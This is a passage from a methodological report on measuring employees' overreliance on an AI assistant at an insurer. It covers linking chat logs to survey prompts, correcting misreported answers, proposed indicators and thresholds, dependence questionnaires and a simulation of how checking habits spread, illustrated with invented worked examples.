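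The logs and survey answers must also use the same time zone. GitHub's daily records follow Coordinated Universal Time, so an evening's work in New York can be recorded under the next day. Even with the right dates, daily totals can't be matched to a single survey prompt. The team needs the time of each event, converted to the analyst's local time, and should wait for late records to arrive before matching them to answers.

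Matching logs to a diary requires less precision, because both sources cover whole episodes, but events that overlap in time may be unrelated. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research* joined ChatGPT histories to records of 712,930 paid research tasks. In 12,564 of them, the worker had sent ChatGPT a message between starting and finishing. ChatGPT had supplied or contributed to an answer in only 7,100 of these, according to software that classified the messages. Counting every overlap as assistance would have overstated the number of assisted tasks by 77%. The study limited chance overlaps by leaving out tasks that lasted more than two hours, which people may have left open and forgotten. It also left out tasks from before a person's first ChatGPT message or after the last one, since an empty log in those periods doesn't prove that the person used no AI.

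The insurer should ask for consent to link the logs separately from consent to answer prompts, so that an analyst can agree to one and refuse the other. The consent form in the ChatGPT study said that researchers might use a code "to connect your responses to prior research records", but it did not name the chat histories. An employer's form should name the exact log, the dates covered and every item that will be taken from it.

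The conversations can stay inside the insurer. Counts and colleagues worked in an "eyes-off" environment, where software classified the chats and no person could read them. Only totals came out, each based on at least five users from five customer organisations and approved by Microsoft's privacy staff. The insurer's software could similarly produce one line per prompt, containing a code number for the analyst, whether the assistant was in use, and how many outputs had arrived since the last prompt. The outside team would then join these lines to the answers.

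This protection makes the classification harder to verify. Counts and colleagues refined their instructions to the classifier on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, which may differ from office chats. In the study of research tasks, a person was able to read 100 randomly chosen overlapping tasks, and agreed with the software on 88 of them about whether ChatGPT had contributed. The insurer could ask a few analysts for permission to run the same check.

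### Whether people who share logs are different

In the same study, 767 of 2,884 eligible people donated their ChatGPT histories. Months later, the researchers asked those 767 for their task records as well, and 425 agreed. The 425 had used ChatGPT about as much as the other 342, which is some reassurance that the second request didn't favor heavier or lighter users. But the comparison leaves out the 2,117 people who didn't donate a chat history, and they could be more private, heavier users or busier.

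A few refusals can greatly affect the results because AI use is often concentrated among a small number of workers. The 21 heaviest users among the 408 workers with usable records accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted tasks. Without them, the share of tasks that involved AI falls from 1.00% to 0.40%. If the analysts who rely on AI most are also the ones who decline, the insurer's log sample will look far more independent than its workforce.

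The insurer can check whether workers who share their logs use the assistant more than others do, without identifying anyone. Suppose 40 of the 150 study participants share their logs and send an average of 12 messages a day, while the whole office of 200 averages 9. The other 160 must then average 8.25, so the volunteers are heavier users of the official assistant. This comparison leaves out private tools, but the prompts cover them, so the outside team should also compare the prompt answers of participants who shared their logs with those of participants who didn't.

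Asking for logs after the study period rather than before may help, because analysts who know from the first day that someone will examine the official log may move to a private chatbot. In the ChatGPT study, people had donated their chats before anyone asked for their task records, which made it harder to hide a particular use.

### Weighting for missed prompts and unequal hours

Before correcting wrong answers, the insurer has to make the answers represent working time. Each should count in proportion to the hours it stands for:

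weight of an answer = hours worked ÷ prompts answered in those hours

Consider two invented analysts who each receive 25 prompts in a week:

| | Full-time analyst | Part-time analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 37.5 | 20 |
| Prompts answered | 15 | 20 |
| Answers saying AI was in use | 6 (40%) | 2 (10%) |
| Weight of each answer | 2.5 hours | 1 hour |

Pooling the answers gives 8 out of 35, or 23%, which is too low because the part-time analyst answers more prompts and works fewer hours. With the weights, AI was in use for 17 of 57.5 hours, or 30%. The simple average of the two people is 25%, which is the right figure for a typical analyst but not for the company's working time. The choice between describing workers and describing their work can change a result greatly. In the ChatGPT study, 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a research task at least once, but only 1% of the tasks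 involved it.

The same rule corrects for prompts missed during busy hours. In the earlier example, it gives each busy answer a weight of 25 ÷ 15 = 1.67 and each other answer 75 ÷ 85 = 0.88, which restores the true 30%. Uneven weights reduce precision, but the loss here is small, with the 5,625 answers worth about 5,200 equally weighted ones. The loss grows quickly in small groups, where one reply might represent an entire hectic week, so the insurer should calculate weights for broad groups of analysts and hours.

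### Correcting a misreported yes-or-no answer

The weighted 30% is still a share of answers, and some of them are wrong. Two numbers describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of moments with AI in use at which people say "yes", and specificity is the share of moments without AI at which they say "no". The 40 analysts who shared their logs answered 1,500 prompts, with these results:

| Invented prompts | Log shows AI in use | Log shows no AI | Total |
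|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst says yes | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Analyst says no | 100 | 950 | 1,050 |
| Total | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

If the log is right, sensitivity is 400 ÷ 500 = 0.80 and specificity is 950 ÷ 1,000 = 0.95. The "yes" answers consist of real use that people report plus false alarms:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

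true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the insurer, this is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 33.3%. The log gives the 40 volunteers' rate directly (500 ÷ 1,500), so the formula is needed only to correct the answers of the other 110 participants.

The size of the correction depends on how common AI use is. With these error rates, an observed share of 20% stays the same because missed uses and false alarms cancel out. An observed 60%, as in the busy hours, becomes 73%. An observed 4% becomes −1.3%, an impossible value, so false alarms alone could explain all the "yes" answers. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, people say "yes" equally often with and without AI, and no formula can recover the true share from their answers.

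Correcting the estimate also widens its margin of error by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.75. The margin grows from 3.4 points in the original design to about 4.5, and grows further once the insurer allows for the uncertainty in the two error rates, which come from only 40 people.

The correction also assumes that people who kept their logs private make the same errors as those who shared them. This is doubtful, since someone who hides AI use from an employer has good reason both to withhold the logs and to answer "no" falsely. If the other 110 analysts also said "yes" 30% of the time but their answers had a sensitivity of only 0.60, their true share would be 45%. The insurer should therefore publish the corrected figure for a range of plausible sensitivities.

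### If the log is wrong

If a faulty log is treated as the truth, its errors carry over into the corrected estimate. At 50 prompts, analysts said "yes" but the log was empty. If they were all using private chatbots, those answers were correct. AI was then in use at 550 of the 1,500 moments, sensitivity was 450 ÷ 550 = 0.82, and specificity was 1. The formula now gives 36.7%, which is still too low if some analysts used a private chatbot and answered "no".

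The log can also record use that didn't happen. Suppose the assistant was merely open in a forgotten window at the 100 prompts where analysts said "no" and the log showed use. If the 50 "yes" answers without a log entry were also wrong, analysts were using AI at only 400 moments, or 26.7%. The same 1,500 answers are therefore consistent with anything from 27% to 37%, depending on how the insurer resolves disagreements between the answers and the log.

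More data of the same kind won't resolve this. It helps to ask separate questions about the official assistant and any other AI tool, and to compare the log only with answers about the official assistant. The outside team can also ask analysts, on the same day, about a random sample of mismatches. Neither step solves the problem of hidden private use, and error rates for the official assistant may not apply to tools the company forbids.

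### Differences between workers and changes within one worker

With answers and logs joined, the insurer can ask whether heavier AI use goes with less checking. There are two versions of this question. One compares analysts who use AI a lot with analysts who use it little. The other compares an analyst's heavy days with her own light days. The answers can point in opposite directions:

| Invented analyst | Light day: AI-in-use share | Light day: unchecked | Heavy day: AI-in-use share | Heavy day: unchecked |
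|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 60% | 20% |

Analyst C uses AI the most and has the lowest unchecked acceptance rate, perhaps because she has learned where it goes wrong. But all three analysts have higher rates on their heavy days, perhaps because those days are rushed. Each analyst's rate rises by 10 points when her own AI use rises by 10, yet a line fitted through all six days would fall by about 8 points for every 10 points of extra use. A manager who saw only that line might encourage more AI use to improve checking.

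To separate the two, the insurer splits each day's AI use into the analyst's average and that day's difference from it, and estimates

unchecked rate = *a* + *b* × analyst's average use + *w* × (use that day − analyst's average use)

Here *b* describes differences between workers and *w* describes changes within one worker. In the example, *b* is −1 and *w* is +1.

Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of anything about them that stays the same, such as experience or a careful temperament, but not the effect of things that change from day to day. If a storm brings in many more claims, analysts may use AI more and check less without either causing the other. The Copilot experiment dealt with this by comparing changes in workers who had Copilot with changes in colleagues at the same firm who had been randomly assigned to go without it. The insurer could do something similar by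 giving a new AI feature to a random half of its analysts first.

Wrong answers are a bigger problem when comparing the same worker on different days than when comparing different workers. A worker's AI use usually varies less from day to day than it does across an office, so the same amount of random error hides more of the real variation. Five prompts a day give only a rough measure of an analyst's AI use that day. A log that records the whole day can be more useful than the prompts, even if it covers only one tool, provided that analysts don't switch to private tools on their busiest days.

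## Turning the measurements into indicators of overreliance

After correcting its estimates, the insurer will have dozens of figures on how analysts use AI, but no single figure is enough to identify overreliance. The six indicators below are a proposal, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Indicator and formula | Data | Why include it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-in-use share**: working time with AI in use ÷ all working time | Random prompts, corrected with logs | Context: how much work a problem could affect | Heavy users can be careful |
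| **Delegation depth by task**: tasks at each of the four levels ÷ all tasks of that kind | Prompts or diaries | Separates handing over a decision from handing over the wording | Analysts may understate how much judgement they hand over |
| **Unchecked acceptance rate for costly outputs**: costly outputs used without any check ÷ all costly outputs received | Follow-up questions and records of opened files | Covers the outputs where checking is most worthwhile | A glance can pass for a check, and somebody has to decide which outputs are costly |
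| **Wrong-output acceptance rate**: wrong outputs used without correcting the error ÷ all wrong outputs received | Planted errors and audits | Comes closest to the definition of overreliance | Depends on which errors the insurer plants |
| **Rejection of correct output**: right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs received | Correct outputs in the same tests | Exposes analysts who catch errors by objecting to everything | Some analysts rewrite good letters as a matter of taste |
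| **Performance without AI**: test claims decided correctly ÷ all test claims | Closed claims, handled without the assistant | Shows whether analysts keep their skills | A low score may only reflect inexperience |

The last indicator is needed because work done with AI can hide a loss of skill. *Generative AI as an External Cognitive Tool* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which generative AI without guardrails improved performance during practice but left it poorer once the AI was gone. The insurer should test analysts before they start using a new assistant and again a year later, since a single score can't show a decline.

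Asking analysts to rate their own skills is unlikely to work as a substitute. *Beyond AI Literacy* pooled three studies in which people rated their knowledge of AI and also took a test. The correlation between ratings and test scores was 0.055, with a confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. Handling claims is a different skill from knowing about AI, but the result is a reason not to rely on self-assessment.

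### Two teams, ranked by each indicator

Suppose two teams of 20 analysts handle the same number of claims each month. Correcting an error takes 40 hours for a high-stakes AI output and half an hour for a routine one. The heavy-use team receives 1,000 outputs, 200 of them high-stakes, and checks only those 200. The light-use team receives 200 outputs, 80 of them high-stakes, and uses them all without checking any. For both teams, 5% of outputs are wrong, and a check catches 80% of errors.

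| Invented monthly figures | Heavy-use team | Light-use team | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-in-use share | 50% | 10% | Heavy-use |
| Refusal letters where AI also made the decision | 30% | 5% | Heavy-use |
| Unchecked acceptance rate, costly outputs | 0% | 100% | Light-use |
| Unchecked acceptance rate, all outputs | 80% | 100% | Light-use |
| Wrong outputs used | 42 | 10 | Heavy-use |
| Wrong-output acceptance rate | 84% | 100% | Light-use |
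| Correct outputs rejected | 2% | 0% | Heavy-use |
| Test claims decided correctly without AI | 75% | 85% | Heavy-use |
| Hours spent putting errors right | 100 | 163 | Light-use |

The heavy-use team lets through four times as many errors, but only two of them are serious, compared with four for the light-use team. The heavy-use team's 200 checks take about 17 hours at five minutes each, and redoing the 19 correct outputs it rejected takes about 10 more hours at half an hour each. Its total is then 126 hours, still well below the light-use team's 163. The comparison leaves out the time AI saves and any mistakes the light-use team makes in work it does by hand.

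The light-use team should start checking its refusal letters, while the heavy-use team may need practice at deciding claims without AI. A single index would hide this difference. The average of the AI-in-use share, the overall unchecked acceptance rate and the wrong-output acceptance rate is 71 for the heavy-use team and 70 for the light-use team. If the unchecked acceptance rate is given double weight, the heavy-use team scores 74 and the light-use team 78, so which team looks worse depends on the weights.

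Ibrahim and colleagues note that some studies add overreliance and underreliance together, while others take their ratio or keep them as two dimensions. Adding them gives the same score to an analyst who accepts every output and one who rejects every output. The first accepts 100% of wrong outputs and rejects 0% of correct ones, and the second has the opposite rates, so the sum is 100 for both.

*Beyond AI Literacy* similarly objects to weighted totals because they let strength in one area offset weakness in another. It proposes separate requirements instead, so knowing a lot about AI would not excuse failing to verify a claim. It does not test whether such rules classify people more accurately. The insurer can still report the six indicators side by side and set limits only where crossing them does identifiable harm.

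### Thresholds that change with the error rate

A sensible limit on unchecked acceptance follows from the break-even point for checking, written here as an error rate:

break-even error rate = minutes per check ÷ (share of errors a check catches × minutes lost to an uncaught error)

This threshold is 5 ÷ (0.8 × 2,400), or 0.26%, for the insurer's costly outputs and 5 ÷ (0.8 × 30), or 21%, for its routine ones. The assistant's measured error rate of 5% falls between the two, so analysts should check every costly output and no routine ones, as the heavy-use team does. A company-wide limit of, say, 50% on unchecked acceptance would have marked that team as a problem.

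The insurer might allow a 5% unchecked acceptance rate for costly outputs, to leave room for honest exceptions. It should also allow for chance. If analysts left 6 of 60 sampled outputs unchecked, the rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from just under 5% to 20%. Because that interval includes the 5% limit, the insurer has reason to collect more data before concluding that analysts have exceeded it.

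The limit should change as models improve. If the error rate for costly outputs fell below 0.26%, checking each one would take more time than it saved. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, the insurer would have to audit about 1,150 such outputs without finding an error. The insurer should repeat the audit whenever the model changes, because a new model can be better on average but worse at one kind of claim.

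The same unchecked acceptance rate does less damage when errors are rarer. The light-use team's rate is 100%, and its 80 unchecked costly outputs lead to 160 hours of repairs a month at an error rate of 5%, but only 32 hours at 1%. A fixed limit on the wrong-output acceptance rate would also be misleading, because in Lijo's model that rate rises as AI improves, even among workers who check sensibly.

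Rarer errors also make planted-error tests less like ordinary work. An analyst who receives 100 outputs a month at an error rate of 5% receives five real errors, so one planted error adds little. At 0.1%, she would receive one real error every ten months, and a planted error every month would make errors 11 times as common, which might lead her to check more. To avoid planting more errors than occur naturally, the insurer could plant at most 20 a month across its 200 analysts. It needs roughly 95 for a margin of error of 10 percentage points, which would take nearly five months.

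### Three tests for an indicator

A good indicator of overreliance should rise under time pressure, predict errors that reach customers, and stay stable when reliance hasn't changed.

To test the effect of time pressure, the insurer could give analysts copies of closed claims and set a random half of them a tighter deadline. The Offloading Score has passed a similar test with developers. However, finding no change can be a good sign. If the unchecked acceptance rate for costly outputs stays low under a tight deadline, analysts may be saving time on routine outputs so they can keep checking the costly ones. Planted errors would show whether those checks still caught mistakes.

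For the prediction test, the insurer could compare each indicator in one quarter with the errors that reach customers in the next, allowing for the number and difficulty of claims. It should find those errors by auditing a random sample of letters, because customers don't notice or report every mistake. Costly errors are too rare to compare individual analysts, so the insurer would have to compare groups. The light-use team makes four a month, which is one per analyst every five months.

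To test stability, the insurer could measure the same analysts twice, two weeks apart, with the same tool and similar work. The two sets of scores should be highly correlated and have the same average. Checking the average matters because the correlation would be perfect even if everyone's score rose by ten points.

An indicator should also stay the same if the AI improves but people still accept right and wrong outputs at the same rates. The share of all outputs that analysts accept fails this test. Suppose an analyst accepts every right output and half of the wrong ones. If the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, her overall acceptance rate rises from 90% to 99%, even though she still accepts half of the wrong outputs.

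### How questionnaires on AI dependence compare

An employer may prefer a questionnaire to diaries or experience sampling because it takes only a few minutes. *Generative artificial intelligence dependency* (Goh, 2025) develops an 11-item scale covering preoccupation with AI, negative consequences, and discomfort without it. *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* (Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter, 2026) tests a Turkish version on 640 people. The scale in *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* also covers trust in AI content, with items such as "I often copy the content generated by GAI without any changes".

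*Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 statements about emotional, functional and cognitive dependence, and about loss of control. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) measures something closer to the opposite of overreliance, using 13 statements about verifying AI output, wanting to understand how AI works, and reflecting on its effects.

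| Scale | What the scores have been compared with | Correlation on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Dependency Scale (Goh) | Task performance and critical thinking; no outside measure for the Turkish version | 0.87 after one week |
| GAI Dependence Scale | Another dependence scale; intention to keep using AI | 0.81 after four weeks |
| Student scale (Wu and colleagues) | Academic confidence; reported AI use | None; the two samples were different students |
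| Critical thinking scale (Lau and colleagues) | Accuracy in a fact-checking task | 0.70 after one week, 0.65 after two |

None of these comparisons involves errors that reached a customer. *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* reports "predictive validity", but the scale predicts how strongly people intend to keep using AI, and satisfied, careful users may intend to as well. Wu and colleagues label an average of 3.5 or more out of 5 as high dependence, but they did not base this cut-off on a score at which students' work gets worse.

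Lau and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they tested what people did. They had 191 people judge 12 statements from a chatbot. Some statements had useful source links, while for others the links were broken, irrelevant or missing. People who scored one point higher on the scale were about 7 percentage points more accurate, which is less than one extra correct judgment out of 12. The scores explained 6% of the variation in accuracy, too little to identify which analysts let errors through.

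Dependence scores are also a poor measure of how much people check AI output. In a separate sample of 290 people, Lau and colleagues found that those more dependent on AI were slightly more likely to describe themselves as critical users (a correlation of 0.19). Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, likewise found that dependent reliance and critical evaluation were distinct among 382 undergraduates.

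The evidence on time pressure is weaker still. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* (Liu, Zhuang and Wang, 2026) found that students under more academic stress reported more dependence. But this was a survey, so it can't show that a tighter deadline would raise anyone's dependence score.

The retest results are fairly good, but a stable score may also miss a real change in reliance. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a review, calls for more evidence on prediction and sensitivity to change. Scores on scales about a specific piece of work can instead change with the task. *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem solving* reports that students described more "thoughtless" use when building a 3D maze than when drafting a policy. An insurer that used such a scale could mistake a change in the mix of claims for a change in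 how much its analysts rely on AI.

Scales used with workers vary just as much. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects*, which covers AI dependence and work engagement, adapted eight items from a smartphone addiction scale. The sample item for "AI reliance" in *Transforming work or eroding social capital?* is about spending a significant amount of time interacting with AI, which is closer to the AI-in-use share. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) is closer to overreliance because it asks software engineers about using AI-generated code without human review. The insurer could use a dependence scale to learn whether analysts feel anxious without AI, but it shouldn't treat the score as an indicator of overreliance.

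### When indicators become targets

People judged by a number find ways to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the insurer tells the light-use team to reduce its unchecked acceptance rate for costly outputs to 5%. The analysts could comply by opening each claim file for ten seconds. If such checks catch only 10% of errors, the recorded rate falls from 100% to 5%, but the costly errors that get through fall only from 4 to about 3.6 a month.

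Other indicators can be gamed in other ways. Analysts could classify difficult letters as routine so that they no longer count as costly. Rewarding people for catching planted errors would encourage them to reject correct outputs, and limiting AI use would lead some people to use it on their private phones instead.

Reporting related indicators together makes these tricks easier to detect. If unchecked acceptance falls sharply but the wrong-output acceptance rate doesn't, the new checks are probably superficial. If both fall while rejection of correct output rises, analysts may simply have become more suspicious. The insurer already bans using the data for appraisals. It should also ban using it for bonuses, and use the indicators to decide where to improve training, tools or deadlines.

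### Visible habits and a simulation of how they spread

Publishing an indicator can change behaviour even without a target. If the insurer announced that analysts use 80% of AI outputs unchecked, those who check everything might conclude that they are wasting their time. Biswas (2026) simulated how such habits might spread in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*.

The simulation gives each of 400 artificial workers a task at each of 100 steps. They can do it alone, accept an AI's answer, or check the answer first. Their choice depends mostly on how well they expect each option to turn out, and they update their trust in the AI after each result. Workers learn how good an answer was only if they check it, and accepting it unchecked leaves them with an overly favourable impression. In some versions, workers also become more inclined to accept answers unchecked when they see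 others do so.

With a poor AI and hard tasks, strengthening this social influence from zero to its maximum reduced checking from 29% of choices to 0.2%. Letting workers learn from each other's results, without the social influence, made their trust more alike but didn't raise average overreliance. Biswas then tried three remedies at a moderate level of social influence:

| Simulated condition | Choices that involved checking | Regret |
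|---|---|---|
| Workers see others' unchecked use | 4% | 0.22 |
| They also see others' checking | 100% | 0.07 |
| Unchecked use has 40% less influence | 17% | 0.20 |
| Checking costs 75% less effort | 12% | 0.24 |

Regret is the value lost compared with always making the best choice. Making checking visible worked best and making it easier worked worst, but the remedies weren't tested at equal strength. Biswas set the influence of seeing others check at more than three times that of seeing unchecked use, and a weaker setting brought only a partial recovery. In a separate analysis of the same difficult conditions, the effort of checking affected overreliance more than any other factor tested. The simulation therefore doesn't show that an employer should publicise checking instead of making it easier.

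The simulation also produces reversed rankings like those of the two teams. On hard tasks without social influence, workers with a good AI had less overreliance than those with a poor one (0.12 against 0.28) but more regret (0.44 against 0.17). Workers with the good AI deferred to it even when they would have done better alone. Those with the poor AI lost less by deferring because their own answers were often poor too.

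A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce a pattern, and which way the result moves when one of them changes, but not whether the assumptions are true of claims analysts. Biswas built in the rule that unchecked use encourages more unchecked use, so the decline in checking is partly a consequence of that rule. Biswas presents the results as qualitative and suggests testing them in field experiments.

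The insurer could run an experiment by dividing its analysts into 20 teams of ten and showing ten randomly chosen teams how often their colleagues check costly outputs. It would have to compare teams rather than individuals, because analysts in a team see the same figures and influence each other. If teams' checking rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points. The experiment could detect a large effect like the one in the simulation, but it could easily miss a modest one.
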